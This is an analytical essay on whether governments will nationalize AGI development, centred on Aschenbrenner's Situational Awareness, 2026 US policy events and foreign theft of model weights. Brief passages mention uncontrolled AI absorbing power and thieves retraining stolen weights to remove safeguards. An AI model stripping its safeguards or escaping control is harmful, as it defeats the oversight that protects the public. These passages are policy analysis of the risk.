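# The forecast that governments will nationalize AGI development

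## What it would mean to nationalize AGI development, and who predicts it

To nationalize a private company or industry is to bring it under state ownership or control. Since 2024, some writers and technology executives have predicted that governments will in some sense nationalize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The best-known version of this prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have a government-led AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, because the technology would by then be too important militarily to leave to start-ups.

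A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models today. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training runs huge amounts of data through many thousands of specialized chips and produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model. A lab would be an unusual company to take over. Its most valuable possession, the weights, fits on a few hard drives, perhaps a few hundred researchers know how to make the next model, and the chips often belong to a separate cloud company. A government that wanted to direct AGI development would need some control over the weights, the researchers and the chips.

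The forecast is mostly about the United States because the leading labs are American or, like London's Google DeepMind, have an American parent. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists the tools Beijing can already use on private developers: cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, allocation of computing power, and party channels. With these, Beijing can make a private lab behave like a national asset while leaving its owners in place, so a formal seizure would add little in China, while a takeover in the United States would be a much bigger departure from current practice.

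### Four degrees of state control

People use "nationalization" for at least four different arrangements, and some of the disagreement about the forecast is about the word. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts state shareholdings, subsidies, government purchasing and export controls, and concludes that "the nationalization of AI has already begun". About a month earlier, The Cairo Review had judged the United States "not close to formal nationalization". The two judgements are compatible because Kalash uses the word more broadly.

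The mildest arrangement is oversight, in which officials monitor the company but leave decisions to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, observe tests of important equipment and ask staff about safety concerns. They don't run the reactor, but if they find a serious problem, they tell the operator and the NRC's managers, and the commission may then take enforcement action. The AI equivalent would be a government evaluator stationed at the lab.

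Compelled service is a step up in government control: a company must put the government's orders first but otherwise carries on as before. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, lets the president give defence orders priority over a company's other business. With some exceptions, the company must accept these "rated orders", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) forbids it to discriminate against them by, for example, charging more. If a rated order conflicts with ordinary work, the company must delay the ordinary work, according to the *Processing DPAS Rated Orders Flowchart* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system. The company has 15 working days to answer, or 10 if the order carries the higher of two ratings, and it may pass the priority down to its own suppliers. The duty binds every firm physically located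 in the United States, including foreign-owned firms, according to BIS's FAQ, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024).

Under operational control, the state would decide what a frontier AI lab trains, who may use it and when it is released, whoever owns the company. Pantex, a federal plant near Amarillo, Texas, that maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons, is a partial parallel. The government decides what work is done there, but a private company's staff work on the warheads. According to the *Pantex Plant* page of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, PanTeXas Deterrence holds the contract to run the plant from November 2024 to October 2029. Pantex describes the company as a joint venture led by a subsidiary of BWX Technologies, with the Texas A&M University System among the partners. The parallel with AI is imperfect because the government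 also owns the Pantex site.

Nationalization could also mean government ownership, as with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates and sells electricity and has no private shareholders. Kim (2026) recounts its origins in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson started building a dam and factories on the Tennessee River to supply the explosives industry. Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the TVA followed.

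Ownership and control usually go together, but a government can have either one without the other. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it 5 percent of its shares. Kalash describes how such a stake could be entirely passive. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with the votes capped or suspended, and the government would get no special power over what the models produce. A government that owned 5 percent of every frontier lab on those terms would share in the profits without directing any of the labs.

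The rights that come with a government's shares matter more than the size of its stake. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill, which would take half the stock of the largest AI firms through a one-off tax payable in shares. Those shares would carry votes and board seats. A "golden share" can be tiny and still let a government veto a major decision.

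The opposite case is a private firm that may sell a product only to the state. Aschenbrenner's example in *Situational Awareness* is Boeing, an investor-owned company that sells airliners freely but can sell stealth fighters only to the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes much greater government control. Shareholders would keep their shares, but the president might use the Defense Production Act to make AI companies accept government contracts, and might also direct so much of the supply of computing power to a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

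Total nationalization means that the state takes both ownership and control of a company or of its AI development. Soft nationalization, a term from the 2024 debate, means that state control grows one measure at a time without full ownership. The line between soft nationalization and ordinary regulation is unclear. Most American industries are subject to inspections and licensing, and hardly anyone would say that the government has softly nationalized the airlines. For the term to mean more than regulation, officials have to take over some of the company's main decisions.

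### How the forecast arose

People in Silicon Valley talked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, for years before most people heard of the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) dates its arrival in the mainstream to Aschenbrenner's manuscript, released on 4 June 2024. He called the programme he predicted The Project, and insisted that he was describing what would happen, whether or not it was a good idea.

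The replies disputed different steps in his reasoning. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027. If AGI is late, a takeover that depends on it will presumably be late too. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputed that military importance leads to state control. It argued that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet electricity was developed through private, decentralized invention and most of it is still private, with the government as one customer among many. That is a fair point against any claim that vital technologies always end up under state control, although the government has also produced electricity through the TVA, which had its origins in the supply of explosives. Another reply accepted that national security would lead the government to get involved, but expected it to acquire powers one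 at a time and to treat total nationalization as a last resort.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the forecast makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. This may be a good reason to dislike the forecast, but if anything the effect would make the forecast more likely to come true. Before the end of 2024, a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI.

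The idea reached a general audience in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it would not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department threatened the company with the Defense Production Act (DPA), and a commentary in Fortune, relayed by SoylentNews, described the threat as "a sort of soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported that, in the weeks around the dispute, Alex Karp of the defence-software company Palantir warned fellow executives that they were inviting a takeover, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a government AGI project didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". The journalist Kevin Roose said he worried that the episode was an "early dress rehearsal".

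By June the subject had become part of ordinary politics. Sanders announced his bill on June 2. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Hours earlier, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had attacked the "nationalization of AI" as a step towards Chinese-style social control. On June 8, Adam Thierer made the free-market case against state control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

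Much of what people have written since then is advocacy, which is easy to mistake for prediction. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a conditional proposal, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes an unconditional one. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) These writers are not forecasting, and whether someone wants a takeover doesn't tell us whether they expect one. Growing advocacy is still some evidence for the forecast, since it shows that the option has become respectable to discuss.

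### What would count as the forecast coming true

Aschenbrenner defined his forecast loosely, writing that The Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". He expected something smoother, perhaps like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. In a footnote, he called his version unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

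This makes the forecast far easier to satisfy. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon, so on a loose reading, "some form" of government AGI project arguably existed by early 2026. The forecast doesn't tell us much if an ordinary defence contract can fulfil it.

*Situational Awareness* also predicts that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. Anyone could check these details from the news, but requiring all of them would be too strict a test. A government could direct several separate labs by contract, without a merger, and Aschenbrenner would still have been right about what matters, which is who is in charge.

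A fair test therefore covers three decisions about the most capable American models: which ones the labs train, who may use them, and when the labs release them. The deadline is 31 December 2028, the last day his dates allow.

- The forecast is true if the US government makes all three decisions for the leading labs, with or without ownership. The evidence would be a law, order or contract that gives officials the final say, and probably also a federal joint venture, a large appropriation or research teams at government-secured sites.
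- It is partly true if the government has that much control over only one leading lab, or if it has a standing power over one or two of the decisions across the industry.
- It is false if the labs still make all three decisions themselves, however many inspectors they host, defence orders they fill or non-voting shares the state holds.

Most people understand "nationalization" to mean total nationalization, so whether that happens needs to be a separate yes-or-no question. The forecast could come true without total nationalization.

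Some government actions would be hard to score against the forecast. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November 2026 suggesting that the government should have authority to block training or releases. A law granting that authority would make the forecast partly true, even though an AI company had asked for it. One-off interventions are harder to score. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, and The Cairo Review found no settled answer to who had the authority to decide such things. That restriction falls short of the forecast because it was a single improvised act rather than a standing power.

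Repeated threats could amount to one, however. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work), expects the executive branch to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". If fear of such controls led labs to clear every release with officials, the government would hold a veto that no statute had granted. A lab releasing a model over an official objection would be evidence against such a veto.

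AGI may also arrive later than Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted a government takeover as AGI got close. If progress stalled and the labs were still independent at the end of 2028, his dates would be wrong, but his claim about what governments do when AGI is close would remain untested.

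## The argument that military stakes will force a takeover

Aschenbrenner spreads his case for The Project over several chapters of *Situational Awareness* and never states it as a formal argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence will decide military outcomes, so even a lead of a few months over a rival matters.
2. Government officials will come to believe this in time to act on it.
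3. Private firms cannot supply the security, the chain of command or the safety decisions that such a technology needs.
4. Contracts and regulation will not make up for what the firms lack.
5. So the state takes charge.

This is a prediction about what officials will do, so showing that a government project would be dangerous refutes it only if officials are likely to agree and hold back. The military claim doesn't have to be true either, because officials who believed that superintelligence would win wars would have the same motive to take over the labs whether or not they were right.

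### How much a lead would be worth

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

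He argues that superintelligence would quickly produce a lead of that size. Billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each calendar year would then bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thinks this lead could be enough for the country to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, by finding submarines with sensors, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and intercepting any remaining missiles.

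The same arithmetic gives a much weaker result for a lead of months. Three months at ten times the normal pace is two and a half years of progress in military technology, far less than the gap between the coalition and Iraq. To argue that a lead of months would be decisive, Aschenbrenner must also assume that AI systems will take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, which he calls an intelligence explosion. The country that got there first might then cripple its rival's forces by hacking, before it had built any new weapons. He calls this "plausible", but he is noticeably more confident about the longer lead.

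An obvious objection is that a country has to build new weapons before it can win a war with them. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a dangerous interval in which the leading country has superintelligence on its computers but no robot factories yet. Patel pointed out that a cruise missile could destroy a giant data centre, which is a fixed target. Aschenbrenner agreed that the rival would be tempted to strike first, and suggested protecting data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had protected West Berlin. If the leader still needs nuclear deterrence during that interval, then its lead hasn't yet made nuclear weapons obsolete, and a few months' advantage is worth less than the argument assumes. But the concession also supports the forecast, because no company can threaten nuclear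 retaliation. If data centres need that protection, the government has a reason to get involved even if the new weapons are years away.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) disputes the more basic assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will get to use it. It argues that uncontrolled AI would "absorb, rather than bestow, power", so the United States and China would be racing to determine which of them loses power to it first. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, likewise says the argument that governments will take over AGI development depends partly on AI staying controllable. Officials who thought superintelligence was uncontrollable would have no reason to build it, but they would have a strong reason to stop companies from building it, which would require power over what the labs train.

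The premise also depends on there being a rival. Aschenbrenner told Patel that if AGI had emerged in 2005, when American power had no serious challenger, the government would have had more room to stay out of it. He considers that period an exception, and others in national security see the present similarly. According to a 2025 commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks, reaching advanced AGI first could give Beijing "a strategic monopoly on global power".

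### Whether officials would act in time

Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that superintelligence is close as the evidence accumulates. He predicts that technology companies will earn more than $100 billion a year from AI, that AI systems will start to automate software engineering, and that there will be some frightening demonstrations. He admits that the government will be late and clumsy, but offers two precedents for a government that was late and then acted on a huge scale.

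One is Covid. He remembers despairing in late February 2020, because infections were growing exponentially and hardly anyone took the threat seriously. By his account, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 percent of GDP.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Washington is too divided to act quickly on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that the government would take control of an industry. Patel objected that the federal response had been a mess apart from the vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, which he said private companies had led. Aschenbrenner replied that the government had made large advance commitments to buy vaccines, and said that The Project would look "closer to Operation Warp Speed". But the vaccine makers stayed private,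 and the government was their customer.

The pandemic was also easier to recognize as an emergency, because every week of inaction made things visibly worse for nearly everyone. Rapid progress in AI can look like good news, especially to officials who care about growth. Aschenbrenner expects the appearance of companies worth $10 trillion to be one of the signs that alert people, but a government could just as easily treat it as a reason to leave those companies alone.

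His other precedent is the atomic bomb, where the delay was much longer. As he tells it in *Situational Awareness*, the physicist Leo Szilard saw early on that a bomb was possible, while others dismissed it as remote. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein sent, and the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium that at first achieved little. Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

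About two years passed between the warning to the president and the start of serious work. At that pace, if officials first took up a warning about AI in late 2026, a project would start around the end of 2028, just as Aschenbrenner's forecast window closes. He could fairly answer that people have been giving warnings like Szilard's about AI for years, so the two years should be counted from a much earlier date.

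In December 1941 the United States also entered the Second World War, after two years in which officials had good reason to fear a German bomb. Aschenbrenner credits the change to growing agreement among scientists, but the effect of that agreement is hard to separate from the effect of the war. He thinks a takeover of AI won't require a war, because a formidable Chinese programme would be frightening enough. Neither precedent shows this, since the government's peacetime action in 2020 was against a disease that was already killing people, and when it acted on a forecast in 1941, a world war was under way. The Project requires a government to act in peacetime on a forecast, or at most on a forecast and an alarming demonstration.

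Roosevelt had no bomb industry to take over. Fermi needed a few thousand dollars and the government was an obvious place to ask, so the government built something new. To start The Project, it would have to give orders to companies that already have investors, customers and their own plans.

It is easy to find cases of delay followed by sudden action if one looks only at emergencies in which the action came. In the case of climate change, it didn't. Aschenbrenner himself cites the record of climate treaties to explain why he doubts that a treaty could restrain an AI race. Scientists agreed about climate change decades ago, and no government has put its economy on a war footing over it, so expert agreement doesn't always lead to mobilization.

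Officials' decisions about AI chips are some evidence of what they believe. Dubach notes that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell chips comparable to its H200 to China, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. An administration that thought a lead of a few months would decide the next war would be unlikely to sell its main rival the means of catching up. Beliefs can change quickly, as they did in 2020, but officials were not then acting as though they accepted Aschenbrenner's military claim.

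Aschenbrenner thinks that the head of a lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. If so, a government that recognized the stakes only after a lab had superintelligence might be unable to take the lab over.

### What private firms cannot supply

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to make a government project necessary. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter on lab security, he says AGI will need data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. The National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defences. Some of this requires powers that companies don't have, such as threatening leakers with prison. He cites an unnamed expert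 who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the probability of theft down to single digits.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that private firms can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms often keep their edge for years, even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. He doubts that they could protect their secrets against a foreign intelligence service with billions of dollars to spend. The government has struggled to do that too. His list of successful state hacking includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* discusses what motivated states can steal even from governments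 with strong incentives to protect it. Aschenbrenner answers that the government's record is imperfect but nobody else has the experience or the legal powers.

Even if he is right about that, the government could lend the labs its guards and expertise without making their decisions. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including lab decision-makers, national-security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, are working on a technical plan to defend frontier AI against foreign states. In a talk titled *Security*, one of the project's leaders said the goal was to make Security Level 5, the top level, an option for US labs within three years. If the project succeeded, a lab could have military-grade security and still choose its own products.

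Aschenbrenner told Patel that intelligence agencies running security for the labs would already control access to everything. He has a point, since an agency that decides who may enter the building and log in to the machines could exclude researchers and customers it dislikes. But that is less control than deciding what the lab trains or when it releases a model.

His simpler argument, about command, is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, Washington will not leave it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He says that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Dubach takes this to mean OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. Patel replied that he would be just as concerned about a president with superintelligence,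 and that American institutions had almost broken several times. This is a serious argument against The Project, but it barely weakens the forecast, because it would dissuade only officials who distrust themselves with that power.

Aschenbrenner also asked Patel whether Dario Amodei would launch a Stuxnet-style attack on Chinese data centres (Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme). Amodei presumably would not, but the government can use a company's model in an attack without deciding what the company trains next. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic was still a private company with its own release plans.

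The remaining argument is about safety. Labs compete, so a lab that pauses by itself to check whether its model is under control risks losing its position to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead to work on safety, which would require the American labs to slow down together. He imagines a week in which tests of a new model are ambiguous, intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights, and somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle this competently, but he claims that start-ups would handle it worse.

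### Whether regulation would be enough

Rival labs could slow down together if a regulator told them all to. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI developed slowly. But he thinks an intelligence explosion would be more like a war, with the situation changing every week, and regulators are used to spending years on standards and careful evaluations.

By mid-2026 the labs themselves were proposing rules with some means of enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two of the proposals. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government evaluator would examine models but could not block their deployment. Anthropic's proposal is closer to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. A regulator with that power could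 act on a dangerous model without running the company that made it.

A veto over deployment would come too late in the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner. In an intelligence explosion, the lab runs its automated researchers on its own computers, and the dangerous system may exist for months before anyone proposes to sell it. A regulator would also need authority over training and internal use, with staff on site who could make a decision within days. Regulation that intrusive, applied across the industry, would make the forecast at least partly true. How far regulation can replace a takeover therefore depends a good deal on how fast AI improves in the final stage of development. If progress is gradual enough for testing before release to catch most problems, officials have little reason to go further.

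### The joint venture he expects

Aschenbrenner told Patel that defence contracts would probably bind the labs and the cloud companies to the government in the joint venture he expects. Patel asked whether Google would then control superintelligence because it had won the contract. Aschenbrenner said that the work would go to "the same companies that would be doing it anyway", which would either be government contractors or have to give the government all their computing power under the Defense Production Act. When Patel worried about AI becoming part of the military, Aschenbrenner asked him whether Skunk Works, the Lockheed Martin division known for secret aircraft, was part of the military.

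Aschenbrenner writes that the labs would merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest that he expects some pressure. As a precedent he cites the commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023, but it is a thin one, because those commitments required far less of the labs than giving up their independence would. Patel doubted that a merger would speed up the work, because at least three companies have separate teams training models and somebody would have to choose between their methods. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google had combined its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, and that the result was doing well. But as Patel said, those groups already belonged to the same company.

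Aschenbrenner expected Congress to be involved because of the cost. He thought that Microsoft could raise hundreds of billions of dollars and that a trillion-dollar computing cluster was possible privately but "going to be tough", and that only the government could get it built fast. Public money would bring public oversight, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge. Public funding would also give the government an easy way to set conditions, but the government loses this if investors are willing to pay. Dubach notes that Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure over four years, involves OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, while Congress has not appropriated the trillions. He does credit Aschenbrenner with being partly right about defence contracting, which has grown.

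The joint venture is a problem for the argument because, if contracts can put the state in charge, then contracts are enough and premise 4 is false as written. The premise has to mean that ordinary contracts, which leave a company free to choose its products and customers, will not be enough. It follows that officials will insist on contracts that give them the final say, but not that they will buy or seize the companies. Boeing, for example, still belongs to its shareholders. A government that already decided what the labs train, who may use it and when they release it would gain little extra security by owning the shares, and it would take on the cost and political fight of acquiring them.

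The government could still take ownership of a lab if the contracts failed, for instance because the lab refused the terms and the government had no other way to replace its leaders, but Aschenbrenner doesn't predict that failure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions as different forms a US national project might take, and leaves open how such a project would bring in the existing developers.

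### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much depends on the difference between ownership and control. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that superintelligence decides military outcomes, a 0.6 probability that officials then believe this in time, and a 0.5 probability that firms then prove unable to cope alone. If all three happen, suppose the state takes ownership with probability 0.3. The probability of ownership by this route is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.063, or about 6 percent.

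If control by contract also counts, the last number should be much higher, because officials who believe that the labs hold a decisive weapon and can't look after it are unlikely to leave them in charge. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 gives 0.168, or about 17 percent. The table shows how each result would change if one step became certain and the others stayed the same.

| Step that becomes certain | Original probability | New result for ownership (was 6%) | New result for any form of control (was 17%) |
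|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence decides military outcomes | 0.7 | 9% | 24% |
| Officials believe this in time | 0.6 | 11% | 28% |
| Firms cannot cope alone | 0.5 | 13% | 34% |
| The state takes over | 0.3 for ownership, 0.8 for control | 21% | 21% |

The final step has the largest effect on the estimate for government ownership. On these numbers, someone who accepted everything Aschenbrenner says about war, Washington and the labs' failings would still put the chance of ownership at only 30 percent. The estimate for government control depends most on whether firms can cope without the government in charge, so evidence about lab security matters more to that estimate than further argument about drones and submarines.

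Multiplying probabilities like this can easily produce an answer that is too low, because each number should assume that the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget to adjust for that. Officials who saw AI as a decisive weapon would probably set a very high standard for the labs' security. If that raised the 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of control would be about 27 percent. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that officials believe the military claim when it is false. If the probability of that mistake is 0.2 in cases where superintelligence is not decisive, and the later steps are just as likely, the chance of control rises from 17 to about 19 percent.

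However, none of these numbers includes a date, and Kannegieter may be right to doubt Aschenbrenner's date. If AGI had an even chance of looking close by the end of 2028, and a takeover had no chance of happening otherwise, the 17 percent would fall to about 8 percent.

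## Foreign theft of lab secrets as a trigger

If American officials learned that China had stolen the weights of the best American model, two of the made-up probabilities above would probably both rise. Officials would be more likely to believe that the technology mattered, because a rival had gone to such trouble to get it, and that the labs couldn't protect it. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that security is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger" for a government takeover. He thinks that once Chinese infiltration of the labs becomes clear, everyone in Congress will have a strong opinion about it.

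### From a theft to a takeover

For a theft to lead to a takeover, roughly this has to happen:

1. A foreign intelligence service obtains a lab's weights or its training methods.
2. Somebody detects the theft and traces it to a foreign government.
3. The news becomes public or reaches Congress.
4. Officials conclude that the labs cannot protect themselves.
5. The government imposes its own security on the labs, and ends up controlling their work.

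A theft can easily go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may see only some odd network traffic or an employee logging in at a strange hour. Even a lab that notices may not know who was behind it, because intelligence services can work through criminals or through employees with their own motives.

The people who find out may also keep quiet. A lab that admits its weights were stolen will alarm its customers and investors, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned of the theft. A hacker obtained internal secrets from OpenAI, and the public didn't hear about it for about a year, according to press coverage cited in *America's Superintelligence Project*. A president who knew of a theft could do a good deal without telling anyone. But Aschenbrenner's version of The Project needs trillions of dollars from Congress, and Congress would have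 to know about the theft before it could appropriate the money in response.

The last step is the most doubtful, since the government can protect a lab without running it. However, very strict security can turn into control. If the weights sit only on machines with no outside connection, customers can't reach the model over the internet, so an order to isolate the weights completely would also determine who may use the model. Officials might hesitate to give that order just after a theft because it would disrupt the labs. They would have lost part of their lead and would want the labs to move faster.

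Even a suspected theft could be a trigger. If a Chinese lab suddenly released a model as good as the best American one, many people in Washington would suspect theft, and widespread suspicion might have the same political effect as proof.

### Why stolen weights differ from stolen blueprints

In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The design saved Soviet scientists a lot of work, but they still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and learn to manufacture the parts.

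Weights are the finished product, so a thief who already had suitable chips could probably run a stolen model within days, and could retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. The thief could also distribute copies for almost nothing. The United States may have years to respond after discovering that a rival has stolen a model's design, but almost no time after a theft of weights. A takeover of the lab would then protect only the next model.

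Weights are harder to steal than a blueprint, though, because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the relevant machines to 10 megabits per second, copying the file over the network takes more than nine days, which gives the lab a fair chance to notice. Someone who can walk out with a hard drive avoids this limit, so a lab has to worry about its staff as well as its network.

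An employee can pass on training methods in conversation, but the thief then needs chips, engineers and time to train a model with them. Methods can stay useful for several generations of models, while stolen weights lose much of their value once better models appear. An intelligence service that wanted to keep up with American labs for years might well prefer the methods, even though a theft of weights would cause a bigger scandal.

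A thief needs chips to use whatever it steals. Running one copy of a model takes relatively few, but running the many automated researchers that Aschenbrenner worries about would take a huge number. The United States could therefore respond to a theft of weights by tightening controls on chip exports, without taking any authority over the labs.

### How well the labs protect themselves

The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, proposed a five-level scale for lab security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

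| Security level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Organized cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| 4 | The ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The trigger depends on the top two levels. A lab at Level 3 might be safe from almost all criminals and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. A lab at Level 4 could lose them if a government such as China's made stealing them a top priority, and Aschenbrenner expects China to do this as AGI gets close.

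Labs' statements about their security are hard to place on this scale. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its security programme was built to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). That describes the programme's purpose but doesn't show whether it could stop a foreign state. A task force hopes to make Level 5 an option within a few years, which suggests that labs are still some way from it.

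Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, give a much bleaker account in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former state hackers, and concluded that all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. Some insiders said executives had shut down researchers' calls for better security.

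By 2025 the Harrises thought that most labs had improved their security somewhat, but not enough. They worried particularly about insiders, since a large fraction of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals and Beijing is known to put pressure on people with family or financial ties to China. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company understood the risk. He guessed that it expected the government to "at most slap them on the wrist" for bad security, but expected to lose everything if it fell behind in the race. If he is right, firms will keep underinvesting in security until somebody forces them to spend more, which is the best argument for the fourth step.

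Outsiders can't check most of this because the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted. "Almost certainly" is the Harrises' inference rather than a finding about any particular break-in. The Harrises and some of the people they interviewed also want the government to do more. But there is public evidence that Chinese hackers can get into large American technology companies. The Harrises cite a case in which state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers.

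If the insiders were right about the weights, foreign states stole them several times before 2024, and no government takeover followed. One explanation is that officials didn't know. The Harrises point out that American agencies don't spy on American companies while China does, so Beijing may at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest progress. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told them that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down." He meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies. His remark directly supports the forecast, but it is one person's guess about how Congress would react. Another explanation is that the models of 2023 weren't dangerous enough for their theft to matter much, in which case the same theft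 in 2028 could have a very different effect.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a fictional forecast in which the leading American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research within a couple of years. Officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in early 2027, before any theft. The president's advisers argue that nationalization would ruin the company that is producing the advances, so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract.

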